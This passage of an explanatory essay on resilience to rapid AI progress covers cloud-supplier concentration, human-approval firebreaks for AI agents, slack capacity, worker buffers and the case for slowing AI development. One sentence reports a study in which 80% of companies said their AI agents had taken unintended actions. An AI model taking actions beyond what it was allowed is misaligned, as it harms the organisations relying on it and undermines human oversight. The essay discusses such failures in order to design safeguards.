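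An obvious structural weakness is dependence on a few suppliers. Collins reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing market. Suppose ten banks rely on one supplier, which has a long outage in 2% of years. All ten go down together once in 50 years. If five of them move to an independent supplier with the same record, all ten go down together once in 2,500 years. Outages that affect at least some of the banks happen about twice as often, and the average number of banks that go down each year is unchanged. But in almost every outage, five working banks can help customers of the other five.

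This works only if the suppliers are independent. Two data centres on the same power grid can fail together, as can two AI models with the same flaw. The Canadian government plans to build a national cloud to make the country less dependent on American companies, but Collins warns that concentrating data centres could still be a problem.

A firebreak limits how far a failure can spread. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, one example could be a rule against changing a payment system without a person's approval. Collins cites a study in which 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions. But approvals take time, so firebreaks like this add to the delay in the lag model. Requiring approval for every routine security fix could do more harm than good.

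Organisations also need slack, and AI provides it only if they keep the extra capacity. Suppose a team of ten can resolve ten incidents a week, and AI doubles that to 20. If managers then cut the team to five, it can resolve ten a week with AI and five without it. It could handle eight incidents a week while the AI was working, but would fall behind during an outage. Competition pushes firms towards the smaller team, just as it pushed them to cut spare capacity before. Collins says that banks already rely on cloud services for work that staff could not easily do by hand. Regulators could require regular drills with the AI switched off, which would show how much work staff can still do without it.

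Buffers can protect workers too. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues that Europe should plan for sudden job losses from AI without waiting for certainty, as it does for energy shortages and pandemics. One possible buffer is to extend unemployment benefits automatically when joblessness jumps. This would cost money but take little of ministers' time, which several crises at once could exhaust.

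Buffers give a system less extra time to respond as AI speeds up. If a system doubles its coping capacity in advance, the delay it can tolerate grows by the time stress takes to double. That adds a year if stress doubles annually, but 3.6 months at the faster pace.

### Acting on AI itself

A small effort to slow AI development might have a large effect, because a handful of companies lead it. If stress doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a six-month delay would bring the ratio to 0.9 instead of 1.6, even if no institution worked faster. Slower development would benefit every system that AI affects, including those with weaknesses nobody has noticed. Governments would also have more time for the slow work of designing laws and institutions, where AI's help is least certain.

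Homer-Dixon reached a similar conclusion about the modern world in general. In his lecture, he calls slowing the growth in the requirement for ingenuity an "overriding imperative". If people don't slow down by choice, he argues, some of their systems will fail catastrophically and slow them down anyway.

A small intervention that has a large effect can also go wrong, and it is hard to know in advance where to intervene. Homer-Dixon's team is using the Polycrisis Core Model to look for policies that would lead to its "Hope" future. But in the 2026 interview he put the probability of the "Mad Max" future at around 30%. That future makes up 17% of scenarios in version 3.0 of the model, and this share is not a probability. A government would need firmer numbers than these before relying heavily on the model to choose policies.

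Slowing AI would delay some of the help along with the harm. Hurricane forecasts would improve more slowly, and engineers would have proofs of correctness for fewer software libraries. The delay doesn't matter in the lag model, because capacity still follows stress at the same distance, but a real slowdown could affect the two unequally. If responsible companies stopped improving their models while criminals found new uses for existing ones, defenders would lose more than attackers.

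A slowdown would also do little about AI that is already available. Firms could go on adopting existing models for years, and some of their staff would still lose their jobs. Nor would a slowdown prevent droughts, wars or network failures caused by badly installed routers, which can overload the same institutions. Enforcing it worldwide might mean giving some authority close control over computing, and that authority could abuse its power.

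It might also fail because one government or company refused to take part. A country that had relied on it alone would then face fast-improving AI without spare staff, a second supplier or any data collected by its regulators.
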